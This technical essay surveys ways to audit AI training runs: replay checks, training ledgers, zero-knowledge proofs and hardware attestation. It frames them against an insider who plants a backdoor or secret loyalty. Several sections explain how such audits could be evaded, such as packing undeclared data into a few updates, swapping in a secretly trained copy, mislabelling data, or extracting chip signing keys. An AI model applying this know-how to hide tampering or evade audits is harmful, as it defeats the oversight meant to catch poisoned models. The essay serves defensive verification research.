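Each update in a training run is a calculation that takes the current weights, a batch of data and some settings, and produces slightly different weights. An auditor who has those inputs can rerun the update and compare the result with the weights the developer saved. This replay check can reveal that something outside the manifest influenced the model, even if the auditor never learns what it was.

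Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, which training moves towards a target value in each example. Each update subtracts 0.1 × 2(w − target), averaged over the batch, from w. If w starts at 2 and the manifest lists one example, with a target of 5, the new weight should be 2 − 0.1 × 2 × (2 − 5) = 2.6. If an insider adds an unlisted example with a target of 9 to the batch, the new weight is 3.0 instead. An auditor who repeats the update with only the listed example gets 2.6 and knows that the record doesn't match the weights.

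In the earlier audit of run 17, the auditor found a forty-first file because the run had read it from the company's storage. An insider who controls the training code could avoid leaving that trace by having the code generate the harmful examples itself, or replace the weights halfway through with those of a privately trained copy. All 40 hashes would still match and the storage system would list exactly 40 files, but the manifest would not describe the run that produced the deployed model. Replaying the affected updates would expose either change.

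The check also has to cover the file that customers use. Developers often compress a model's weights after training to make the model cheaper to run. Compression changes the hash, so the auditor would have to repeat that step too.

### Early methods, 2021 to 2023

Researchers first developed replay checks to settle disputes over who owns a model. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, reasoning that only the real trainer would have the full training history. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that the trainer saves the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and retrains from the first checkpoint in each pair. A segment passes if the result is close enough to the second checkpoint.

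Other researchers soon found ways to fake such a history. A forger who has the final weights can choose supposedly random starting weights close to them, so the weights have little distance to move. The forger can also craft or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in the direction needed. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a forger can produce a history that passes with less computation than honest training takes.

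Proof-of-learning was also designed for a weaker opponent than a dishonest developer, since it assumes the forger has less computing power than the original run used. An executive who wants to hide a model's secret loyalty has the true training history and may be willing to pay for a second run.

#### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify that companies and other countries were following rules on large training runs. In his design, firmware on each AI chip pauses at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights held on that chip, and keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot. The developer also keeps a training transcript of the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a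 transcript that leads to weights matching that hash.

This could catch a developer who presents the transcript of one run and deploys the result of another, because the chips used for the other run would hold snapshots that don't match the transcript. But it works best for very large runs. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days. Suppose an insider fine-tunes a secretly loyal copy on 64 chips for three hours. The expected number of snapshots is 64 × 0.1 × 3/24 = 0.8, so there is a 45% chance that no chip recorded one. Even if a chip did, an inspector would have to examine that chip to find it. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme can't cover small-scale training, which includes much fine-tuning.

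Shavit also left open how to test whether a transcript is genuine. He suggested making developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record.

#### A committed seed and a test for recent memory

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed that suggestion into a method they call proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

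s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example changes the seed, which reorders the whole dataset. A forger therefore can't craft an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because the forger doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that example. In post-training, the starting weights come from an earlier run, so the seed would determine only the order.

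Choi and colleagues then looked for a way to check, with little computation, whether a checkpoint had been trained on the data listed before it. They found that language models briefly overfit to the data they were most recently trained on. They measured this using the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts a text, by subtracting its loss on a training example from its average loss on text held out of training. The gap was usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then it shrank.

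They tested this mainly on GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. An inspector who tests 1% of the examples can check every checkpoint for about 1.3% of the cost of training. The test caught several kinds of forgery:

- When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join.
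- When they invented checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the invented checkpoints showed no fresh memory of the data that supposedly came just before them.
- When they claimed to have trained on data that they had left out, the test could distinguish even a 5% omission from honest training.

Added data is harder to catch because an inspector can't measure a model's memory of text that the inspector doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a run, increasing its size by 5% with code or by 50% with more of the same kind of text. The memory test didn't detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed that the record was false. However, an attacker could reduce the movement by dropping some declared data to make room for the secret data.

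A smaller addition might not produce a noticeable jump. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens, and the 250 backdoor documents mentioned earlier contain about 290,000, or 0.06% of one segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted this way. It is much better at showing that a developer has described the wrong training run than at finding a few hundred undisclosed examples in a run that is otherwise described correctly.

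### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma fingerprint every update and replay a random sample of them while training continues. They designed the system to let researchers trust one another's claims about training data without repeating expensive runs.

#### The chain of records

The record starts with an entry containing the time, a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the training program and a public key. Each update adds an entry with the hash of the previous entry, the next public key and a signature. The system uses each private key for one entry, then puts it through a one-way hash to generate the next, so someone who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys and re-sign earlier entries.

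The system decides whether to check each update only after the trainer can no longer change the recorded result, so the trainer can't limit cheating to updates that won't be checked. The system first records fingerprints of the current weights and of the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of earlier gradients, and hashes the batch of data. It then runs the update and records fingerprints of the result. Finally, it uses a hash of everything recorded so far to generate a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and replays the update if the number is 0.01 or less.

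#### Fingerprinting the weights and data

Computing a cryptographic hash of billions of weights after every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a smaller matrix of fixed, random directions and hash the much smaller result.

Suppose one row of the matrix contains the weights 3, 1 and 4, and the system uses a single direction, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 4)/3 = 5. If someone changes the first weight to 4, the projection rises to 5.67. To bring it back to 5, they have to change another weight, for example by lowering the second from 1 to −1. With l directions, a change that leaves every projection the same has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. Altering more weights makes the change easier to catch during a replay, because the system also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly.

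The system commits to the whole batch with a cryptographic hash and applies a faster hash to every run of tokens of a set length. Anyone who has a passage of at least that length can hash it and check whether it appears in the record. This would help investigators who later suspect a specific text, although a paraphrase would have different hashes. It would also worry a developer with confidential data, because anyone who has the record can test guesses about what the data contains.

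Liu and Sharma also hash the compiled program that performs an update, and measure its size. If the program were large enough to contain a dataset, the trainer could use that data without listing it.

#### What the theorems guarantee

An update is valid if the recorded training program, given the recorded weights, optimizer state and data, produces exactly the recorded result. By the completeness theorem, the verifier accepts with probability 1 if every update is valid and the final weights belong to the record. In the idealised system, an honest developer would therefore never face a false accusation.

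The soundness theorem covers two kinds of cheating. If at least k updates are invalid, the probability that the verifier accepts is at most ε^k, where ε is an upper limit on the chance that an invalid update escapes detection. If all the updates are valid but the developer presents weights from somewhere else, the probability of acceptance is negligible, because the developer would have to break the hash function. The system therefore gives a strong guarantee against swapping the model after training, but its guarantee against tampering during training is weaker and depends on k.

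#### Tests and costs

Liu and Sharma tested the system while pre-training language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of updates. They added, removed and substituted training data, and detected the changes almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without disturbing the fingerprint of its weights, but checking the fingerprint detected every altered model they produced.

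For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The developer bears most of that overhead. A verifier only needs to check the resulting certificate, which takes little memory.

The low overhead depends on trusting a small program that runs on the trainer's own machine, signs the entries and decides which updates to replay. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make it hard to alter. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a record that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a full security audit. An insider at a leading AI company would have far more time and would control the machines running the program.

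The verifier must also know and trust the starting weights. If they already contain a backdoor, every later update could still be perfectly valid.

### How many false updates a random check catches

Suppose the system replays each update with probability p. An invalid update escapes with probability 1 − p, and k of them all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

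1 − (1 − p)^k

| Invalid updates (k) | Caught if 1% are replayed | Caught if 10% are replayed | Caught if 50% are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 460 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so replaying 1% of updates works equally well for detecting 460 invalid ones in a run of ten thousand updates or a million.

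#### Putting the data in a few updates

Liu and Sharma spread their insertions evenly through training, which makes the insertions easier to catch. If an insider adds 250 documents, one per update, 250 updates are invalid, and checking a random 1% of updates has a 92% chance of catching the insider. If the insider packs the same documents into two updates, the chance falls to 2%.

The proof of the soundness theorem (E.12 in the paper) confirms this, because the exponent k is the number of invalid updates, regardless of how much data they contain. The near-certain detection in the tests therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who concentrates the data in a few updates. Such an attack might work less well, since a model may not learn the same behaviour from two unusual batches as from 250 scattered examples, but Liu and Sharma did not test this. Choi and colleagues found that memories fade,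 which suggests that an insider would do better to act near the end of the run.

An insider could hide an entire training run in one update by fine-tuning a copy of the model elsewhere and recording the copy's weights and optimizer state as that update's output. Every later update would follow correctly from there, so k would be 1, and a check of 1% of updates would miss the swap 99 times out of 100.

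Liu and Sharma argue that a cheat who kept restarting until the random checks missed every invalid update would need about 100 full training runs. That estimate is roughly right if there are 460 invalid updates, but a cheat with only one would probably succeed on the first attempt.

#### A weaker guarantee for direct edits

The percentages in the table apply to undeclared data because it normally changes both the weights and the optimizer's state, and a replay compares the optimizer's state in full. Someone who edits only the weights could, in theory, choose an edit that leaves the weights' fingerprint unchanged. The replay would then detect the edit only if it changed the one weight that the replay compares exactly.

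Theorem E.12 covers this worst case, so its general guarantee is far weaker than the table's figures. Suppose the fingerprint uses 205 directions for rows of 2,048 weights. A hidden edit must then change at least 206 weights. In a model with 2.02 billion weights, the guaranteed chance that a 1% check catches such an edit is only about one in a billion. Liu and Sharma tried to evade the fingerprint and failed, which suggests that the real chance is much higher, but this evidence comes from experiments on a small model, and they have not proved it.

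### Choosing what to replay

An auditor can respond to concentrated attacks by replaying more of the training run. A fine-tuning run may last only a few hundred updates, and replaying all of them would take about as much compute as the run itself. A full replay would be a heavy burden for pre-training, but a company might accept it for a short final stage that it considers especially sensitive.

Another option is to look first at the updates that seem unusual. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tried this on fine-tuning that a customer pays an untrusted company to do. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The company hashes a record of every update and saves the full training state at regular intervals. After training, it seals the record so that it can't make changes. The auditor chooses which updates to replay only after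 the record is sealed.

In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 updates, saving the state every five. They falsified the reported loss at update 19 and the reported size of update 35, and skipped update 51. The auditor drew ten updates at random and rejected the record at update 35, whose size was reported as zero but came out at about 0.085 in the replay. By then the auditor had replayed 34 updates, because each check has to start from an earlier saved state. This took about 145 seconds, while the training took 363.

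The extra replaying is useful because the auditor also checks the intermediate updates. In a 200-update run with five skipped updates, a random draw of ten has a 23% chance of including a skipped one. When Xia and colleagues also counted the updates leading up to each target, the chance rose to 55%.

Xia and colleagues then ranked updates by how unusual their reported loss and size were, and sampled more heavily from the top 15%. That group included 9 of the 15 updates for which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 they had skipped. In tests on a smaller model, the ranking reduced audit time by 49% and 67% for two sets of learning-rate changes but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. They set the number of checks using knowledge of where the false updates were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

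They did not test added data, but their method suggests how random and targeted checks could complement each other. Swapping in a secretly trained copy at one update would probably cause a large jump in the weights, which an auditor with the saved states can measure without relying on the company's figures. The insider could spread the jump across 460 updates to make each part inconspicuous, but randomly checking 1% of updates would then catch the insider 99% of the time. A change small enough to fit unnoticed into a few updates could still escape both checks. None of these papers measures how small a change could install a secret loyalty.

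### Making a replay match exactly

An honest replay can still produce slightly different weights because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each step rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units in ways that depend on the hardware, the number of GPUs and the batch size, and the small differences that result grow over many updates.

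The auditor could accept any result within a tolerance, as in proof-of-learning. Xia and colleagues object that an insider could make small changes that stay within the tolerance and accumulate over the run, so they require every bit to match. They replayed 2,100 updates across models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all matched exactly.

The method makes training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the text. Almost all of the slowdown comes from forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, while keeping the records adds less than 1%. The auditor also needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the company.

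In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction. They distinguish determinism (getting the same result each time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting it on different kinds of hardware). Their software fixes the order of every addition, makes all machines round in the same way, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the run. They used it to pre-train a model with 1.61 billion parameters, and released the data, the code, a hash for every update and a checkpoint for every hundred updates. Anyone can replay an update on an ordinary computer, so many people could share the work of checking the whole run.

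The training took about five times as long as it would have with standard, optimised software. Hashing the full training state alone took about six seconds per update, which shows why Liu and Sharma wanted a fingerprint that is faster to compute. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the hashing time, but the remaining slowdown would be hard for a developer to accept in a large run. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking signals from the gradients, likewise argues that exact replay is difficult to combine with optimised training.

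### Replaying reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of mismatches. Usually, one program generates the model's attempts, one token at a time, and another updates the weights. Both calculate the probability of each token. The results should match, but the programs divide the work differently and so round differently.

Developers have their own reasons to make these calculations match. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary software. Its accuracy on a competition exam peaked and then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. When they kept the same recipe but made the calculations match, the model kept improving for all 300 steps.

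Matching used to reduce speed substantially. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines made a model with 8 billion parameters give identical output 1,000 times in a row, but with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the slowdown to about 34% and worked with another project to make a whole reinforcement-learning run reproducible. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers of two other widely used programs demonstrated exact matching on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that some earlier methods could still reduce training speed by up to 91% on larger systems.

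Their own system, Unimatch, took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long per step as the ordinary software on two models of about 30 billion parameters. Where possible, it gives each GPU a complete part of the answer to calculate, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, it converts the partial sums to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Each program can keep its own way of dividing the work.

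Unimatch could make an audit of reinforcement learning much easier, although it is not an audit tool. To replay a step, the auditor would check that the model wrote the recorded attempts, grade them again and recompute the update. Checking an attempt can be faster than generating it because the auditor already has the text, so the model can process all its tokens in one pass. The auditor can then use the recorded seed to confirm that each token was the one the model would have picked. This requires the one-pass calculation to give exactly the same probabilities as the original generation, which Unimatch achieves. The auditor would also need the gradients and updated weights to match.

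Checking the update alone would not reveal whether an insider had written some of the recorded attempts and presented them as the model's. The weights could still have changed exactly as the recorded attempts and scores required. Choi and colleagues' committed seed can't prevent this, because it requires all the data to exist before training starts, and they say their method does not apply to reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma's system hashes each batch as it arrives, so a developer could probably adapt it, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on pre-training.

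If the model used outside tools during an attempt, replaying that attempt would confirm only what the model wrote, so the auditor would have to trust the saved copies of the tools' output.

### Storing the checkpoints

At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Replaying an update also requires the optimizer's state. In a common setup, this includes a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages per weight, at four bytes each, which brings the total to 14 terabytes. Saving all of this after each of 10,000 updates would take 140 petabytes. Saving it after every hundredth update would take 1.4 petabytes, but the auditor would then have to replay about 50 updates on average to check a random one. Checking 100 random updates separately would take about half as much computation as the original run.

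Liu and Sharma give a formula for how often to save the state so that saving and checking add the least time. If saving takes as long as one update and the system checks 1% of updates, the best interval is about 14 updates, which adds about 14% to the run's length. Saving after every update would double the run's length, and saving after every hundredth would add about 50%.

Their system decides immediately whether to replay an update, so it can delete the old state soon afterwards. That solves most of the storage problem, but the check then runs on the developer's machines, controlled by the program that the verifier has to trust. Xia and colleagues' auditor replays updates independently after training, so the company has to keep every saved state until the audit is over. With LoRA, this takes relatively little storage because only the small set of added weights changes. A developer that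 retrains all the weights of a frontier model would have to store far more.

An outside auditor also has to see the data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests running the check on a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the full transcript there, and the machines would check it against hashes the developer had provided earlier and release only the verdict. The auditor would need enough hardware of the right kind to repeat parts of the run. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep the data and weights to itself, but producing the proofs takes far more computation than a replay.

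## The case for proofs that keep the data secret

Post-training data can show competitors how a developer made its model. It may also include private conversations, or text that a supplier licensed in confidence. Developers are therefore unlikely to hand everything to an outside auditor, whose copies could leak. If a developer could prove claims about its training without revealing its data or weights, it would have less reason to refuse an audit.

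Two technologies could let a developer prove claims about its post-training data while keeping the data secret. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer proves that the hidden data meets a stated condition, and the auditor has to trust the cryptography and the choice of condition. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software and inputs it processed, and the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

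### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The toy model in the previous section had one weight, which moved from 2 to 2.6 after training on an example with a target of 5. The developer can prove that this update was correct while hiding all three numbers. In tenths, the old weight is w = 20, the target is t = 50 and the new weight is w′ = 26. The update rule becomes 10w′ = 8w + 2t.

The developer commits to each number x by picking a random number r and publishing the remainder when 3x + 7r is divided by 101. With 5, 11 and 4 as the random numbers, the commitments to w, t and w′ are 95, 25 and 5. The auditor then applies the update rule to the commitments and gets 10 × 5 − 8 × 95 − 2 × 25 = −760, which leaves a remainder of 48 when divided by 101.

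If the rule holds, the weights and the target cancel out of this sum, leaving only the random numbers. The developer combines those in the same way, 10 × 4 − 8 × 5 − 2 × 11 = −22, and reveals the result. The auditor confirms that 7 × (−22) = −154 also leaves a remainder of 48. The auditor now knows that the three hidden numbers obey the rule, but many other sets of numbers that obey it could have produced the same commitments.

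If the developer had also trained on an unlisted example with a target of 9, the new weight would have been 3.0. Its commitment would have been 17 and the auditor's remainder 67, which doesn't match. In this toy version, the developer could cheat by revealing 24 instead of −22, since 7 × 24 also leaves 67. Real systems use arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly find such a number.

A real update also multiplies hidden numbers together billions of times. The developer's software turns each operation into equations, called constraints, and uses random checks to test huge batches of them at once. The resulting proof is short and quick to verify, but producing it takes far more computation than the original update.

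### Proving every update

zkDL, a system from 2023, could prove an update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Other networks took much longer. According to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, a 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

Proofs of language model training became more practical when researchers limited them to the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA proved one LoRA update to a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, a run of 1,000 updates would take almost three days to prove.

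*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects such proofs to a provenance record. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, the root of a Merkle tree containing the dataset, and a hash of a manifest. The tree records each example's source, its licence and the version of the program that prepared it. The manifest lists the permitted sources, the training settings and any quotas, such as a limit on medical examples.

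For every update, the developer proves that each example in the batch belongs to the tree, that the gradients follow from those examples, and that the weights changed as the settings require. The software then combines these proofs into one. The combined proof shows the auditor that an unbroken chain of valid updates leads from the starting weights to the final ones and that the run respected its quotas, without revealing the examples or the gradients. In a private mode, it also hides which examples went into which batch.

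Such a proof would show that the training record is complete and that the weights came from it, which are the second and third of the four claims. If an insider fed a forty-first file into run 17, the developer could not prove the affected updates. This would hold even if the insider put all the added data into one batch, which a random check of 1% of updates would probably miss.

With text of 2,048 tokens, proving an update took 16.8 seconds at the smaller of two main LoRA sizes and 31.2 seconds at the larger, on a server with up to four GPUs. Doubling the length of the text raised the time at the smaller size to 40 seconds. One pass through the main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 updates, so proving them one after another would take about 15 hours at the smaller size with 2,048-token text. Verifying the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. Akgül and colleagues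 don't name the base model or give its size, so their times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

Their proofs also have a margin of error, because the system uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the GPU's usual arithmetic and approximates some functions. It accepts any result close enough to the exact one, so Xia and colleagues' objection to tolerances in replay checks applies here too. The substitute arithmetic made the trained models slightly worse at predicting text, raising a standard measure of error by 2% to 3%.

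The tests covered only LoRA fine-tuning on example conversations. Akgül and colleagues describe how to extend the method to preference training but don't test it, and they say that proving updates to all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation. The verifier also has to trust the starting weights, as with Liu and Sharma's system.

### Cheaper proofs that skip the training steps

A developer could save most of this computation by proving something weaker. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and a company fine-tunes a model on it. The company commits to ΔW, the difference between the old and new weights. It then derives v, a list of random-looking numbers, using secret values from its commitments to the signature and to the dataset's description. Finally, it multiplies each weight change by the matching number in v and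 adds the results to get a fingerprint, B.

The company proves that the signature is genuine, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that it calculated B correctly. Namazi and colleagues argue that this ties the model to the signed data. However, the company does not have to prove that training on that data would produce ΔW. If two weights changed by 0.6 and −0.2, and v is (3, 5), then B is 0.8. If the company also trained on poisoned data and the changes became 1.0 and −0.2, B would be 2.0. The company could prove just as easily that it calculated this value correctly, and the verifier has no independent value of B to compare it with.

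The paper's soundness theorem doesn't close this gap, because it counts a proof as forged only if the proof contains a signature that the authority never issued. A company that holds a properly signed dataset but trains on something else would not have forged a proof under that definition. *ZKPROV* can show that a company possesses an approved dataset, but it can't rule out that the company trained on data outside the record.

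Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 800 medical examples and report proof times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, but they list 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems. They also report the same three times, to the hundredth of a millisecond, for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set of results is probably wrong.

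Liang and colleagues prove how a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on that text without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this to test a confidential model for favouritism towards a company, but would still have to guess any password that triggers a hidden behaviour.

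The choice of cryptography also affects how long such proofs remain convincing. *ZKPROV* uses elliptic curves of about 254 bits, close in size to the signature curves now in doubt. If its curves share the weakness, someone might be able to forge a proof. Akgül and colleagues also tested STARKs, a family of proofs that rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. Their final proof grew from 4.1 to 5.7 megabytes, which is a small drawback for a record that has to last for years.

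### A design for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify training runs on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and argue that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. Their design checks the GPU's actual arithmetic, including its rounding, and covers only a random sample of the calculations:

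1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a private specification of every operation in an update. The auditor commits to a random seed.
2. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every update, and the developer adds the hashes to a chain.
3. A device that the auditor attaches to the network hashes the traffic between machines. Without this outside evidence, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
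4. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals the seed, which determines the updates, layers and values to check.
5. The developer reruns the selected calculations and gives the results to a proof program. The program compares them with the earlier hashes, recalculates the selected values and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes that reveals none of them.

Sampling makes the method practical. By the paper's figures, checking every multiplication in one update to a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years. Checking 4,605 values from most of the large calculations would take about seven hours. If 1% of the values in a calculation are wrong, a sample of that size will almost certainly include a wrong one. If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance falls to 37%.

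The auditor also samples updates, so an insider can again benefit from concentrating the tampering in a few of them. If only one update in a run of 100,000 is bad, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of selecting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe the method as a way to detect large-scale cheating, which suits their immediate aim of enforcing limits on the computing power used in training.

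#### What they measured and what they estimated

Making GPUs produce identical results on every run accounts for most of the overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this on a 7-billion-parameter model using eight GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. These figures don't include a common method of splitting each layer across several GPUs. For that method, the available repeatable settings reduced communication speed by at least 64%, and the team proposes new software to avoid this loss.

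The remaining costs are largely estimates. The team expects hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5% after improving its software. It calculated the cost of proofs by assuming that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 constraints and that a GPU can process a million constraints a second. On those assumptions, proving one full update to the 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $14,000. A mixed set of checks across a $100 million run would cost about $326,000, but would include only ten full updates.

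The central component is a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass, the stage of training that computes how each weight should change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no such proof that works in the GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if that failed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, but this also depends on faster network devices and a reliable way to match network traffic to the calculations that produced it.

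#### Whether it covers post-training

The design is for pre-training and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. To extend it, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds and the grader, then prove that the recorded model wrote each attempt. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, because fixed rules can grade the answers. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several of the largest open models are of this type.

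Ordinary fine-tuning uses much the same calculations as pre-training, so the method could probably be adapted to it. An auditor worried that even one update had been tampered with would want proofs of all of them. Proving 500 updates at $14,000 each would cost $7 million, probably far more than the fine-tuning itself.

The network device would be less useful in post-training because it records only traffic between machines. A fine-tuning run that fits on one machine would send little or nothing over the network, so an insider could prepare a secretly loyal copy of the model on that machine without leaving the outside evidence the design relies on.

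### Attestation by the hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in most servers. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software and sends the hash to the TPM. The chip stores a running value that software can't directly overwrite. It updates this value by hashing it together with each new hash, as in the chained ledgers described earlier, so the final value depends on every hash and their order. The TPM signs the final value with a key that stays inside the chip, and an auditor compares the signed value with the one the approved software should produce.

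*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and the security company Mithril Security used this method to record a fine-tuning run. Their system, AICert, measures the machine's software, then produces a signed certificate that binds hashes of the training code and data to a hash of the resulting weights.

Attestation avoids most of the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because the machine does its normal calculations. But the auditor must know what the measured software does, since a program that downloads extra examples during the run could still have a genuine certificate. Someone the auditor trusts has to read the code, or the developer has to use a public program that others have already examined.

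AICert was an early demonstration that worked only for fine-tuning, on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and with data that was already public. It therefore didn't test the case where a developer wants to keep its data secret. Aguirre and Millet also say that nobody had independently audited the system or tested its resistance to attack. They give no model size or training times.

#### Attested GPUs

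A motherboard's TPM can record which software controls the GPUs, but not the calculations inside them. Some newer GPUs can sign reports about their own firmware and security settings. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, provides these reports and also protects the data a GPU is processing from the rest of the machine. An auditor could combine the GPU's report with one from the main processor to check the whole system.

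This is not yet a signed record of training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Nvidia's system has neither the interface nor the speed to hash all the data that GPUs in one machine exchange during training. They expect dedicated verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. They also object that only a few companies could supply such chips, which would be a problem for countries that don't trust those companies.

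For now, attestation can support a zero-knowledge proof. Akgül and colleagues ran their training software and batch selector in a protected area of the main processor, which increased the running time by 3% to 6%. The processor attested that nobody had modified the software, and the proof covered the calculations.

#### If the suspect owns the machines

Attestation works best when the developer rents machines from a company that has no reason to help it cheat. It is much weaker when the developer keeps the machines in its own building, because it can open them, attach equipment and take as long as it needs. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could also make work falsely appear to be running on protected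 Nvidia GPUs.

An executive who controls a data centre could order similar work under the pretext of maintenance or security testing. The chip's signature would still be valid, but it would no longer show what the machine had done. Locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals would help only if people outside the executive's control looked after them.

An owner could also swap the model after training, without tampering with the chip. To prevent this, customers or inspectors would need attestation of the machines that serve the model, or some other control over them.

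Zero-knowledge proofs are safer in this respect. A developer that owns every machine still can't prove a false statement unless it breaks the cryptography or knows a secret that should have been destroyed when the proof system was set up. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design again requires trust in hardware, because it relies on a network device. Their security analysis assumes that the developer and the device don't collude, and in the basic design the device's secret key is on the developer's side, hidden from the auditor.

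### The conflict between secrecy and audit

A certificate can confirm which dataset the run used. Even a perfect proof or certificate would not show that openly logged data, such as the skewed dataset D3, is harmless, so someone still has to judge its contents. Aguirre and Millet write that their method could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they also list detecting poisoned datasets as unfinished work.

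The developer could also prove something about the data's contents. Akgül and colleagues do this with quotas, and report no violations in any of their runs. But the proof counts examples by the developer's labels. If an insider gives a conversation that promotes the principal the label "general advice", it counts towards the general quota and the proof is still valid.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier inside the proof to show that it flags less than a set share of the data. They would run it on a random sample and use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to put an upper limit on the flagged share of the full dataset. If the classifier flags none of n samples, that limit is √(ln 100 / (2n)) at 99% confidence. For a sample of 10,000 from the 48,200 conversations in run 17, the limit is 1.5%, so about 730 conversations could still be harmful.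 A sharper formula reduces that number to about 22, and checking every conversation would remove the sampling error.

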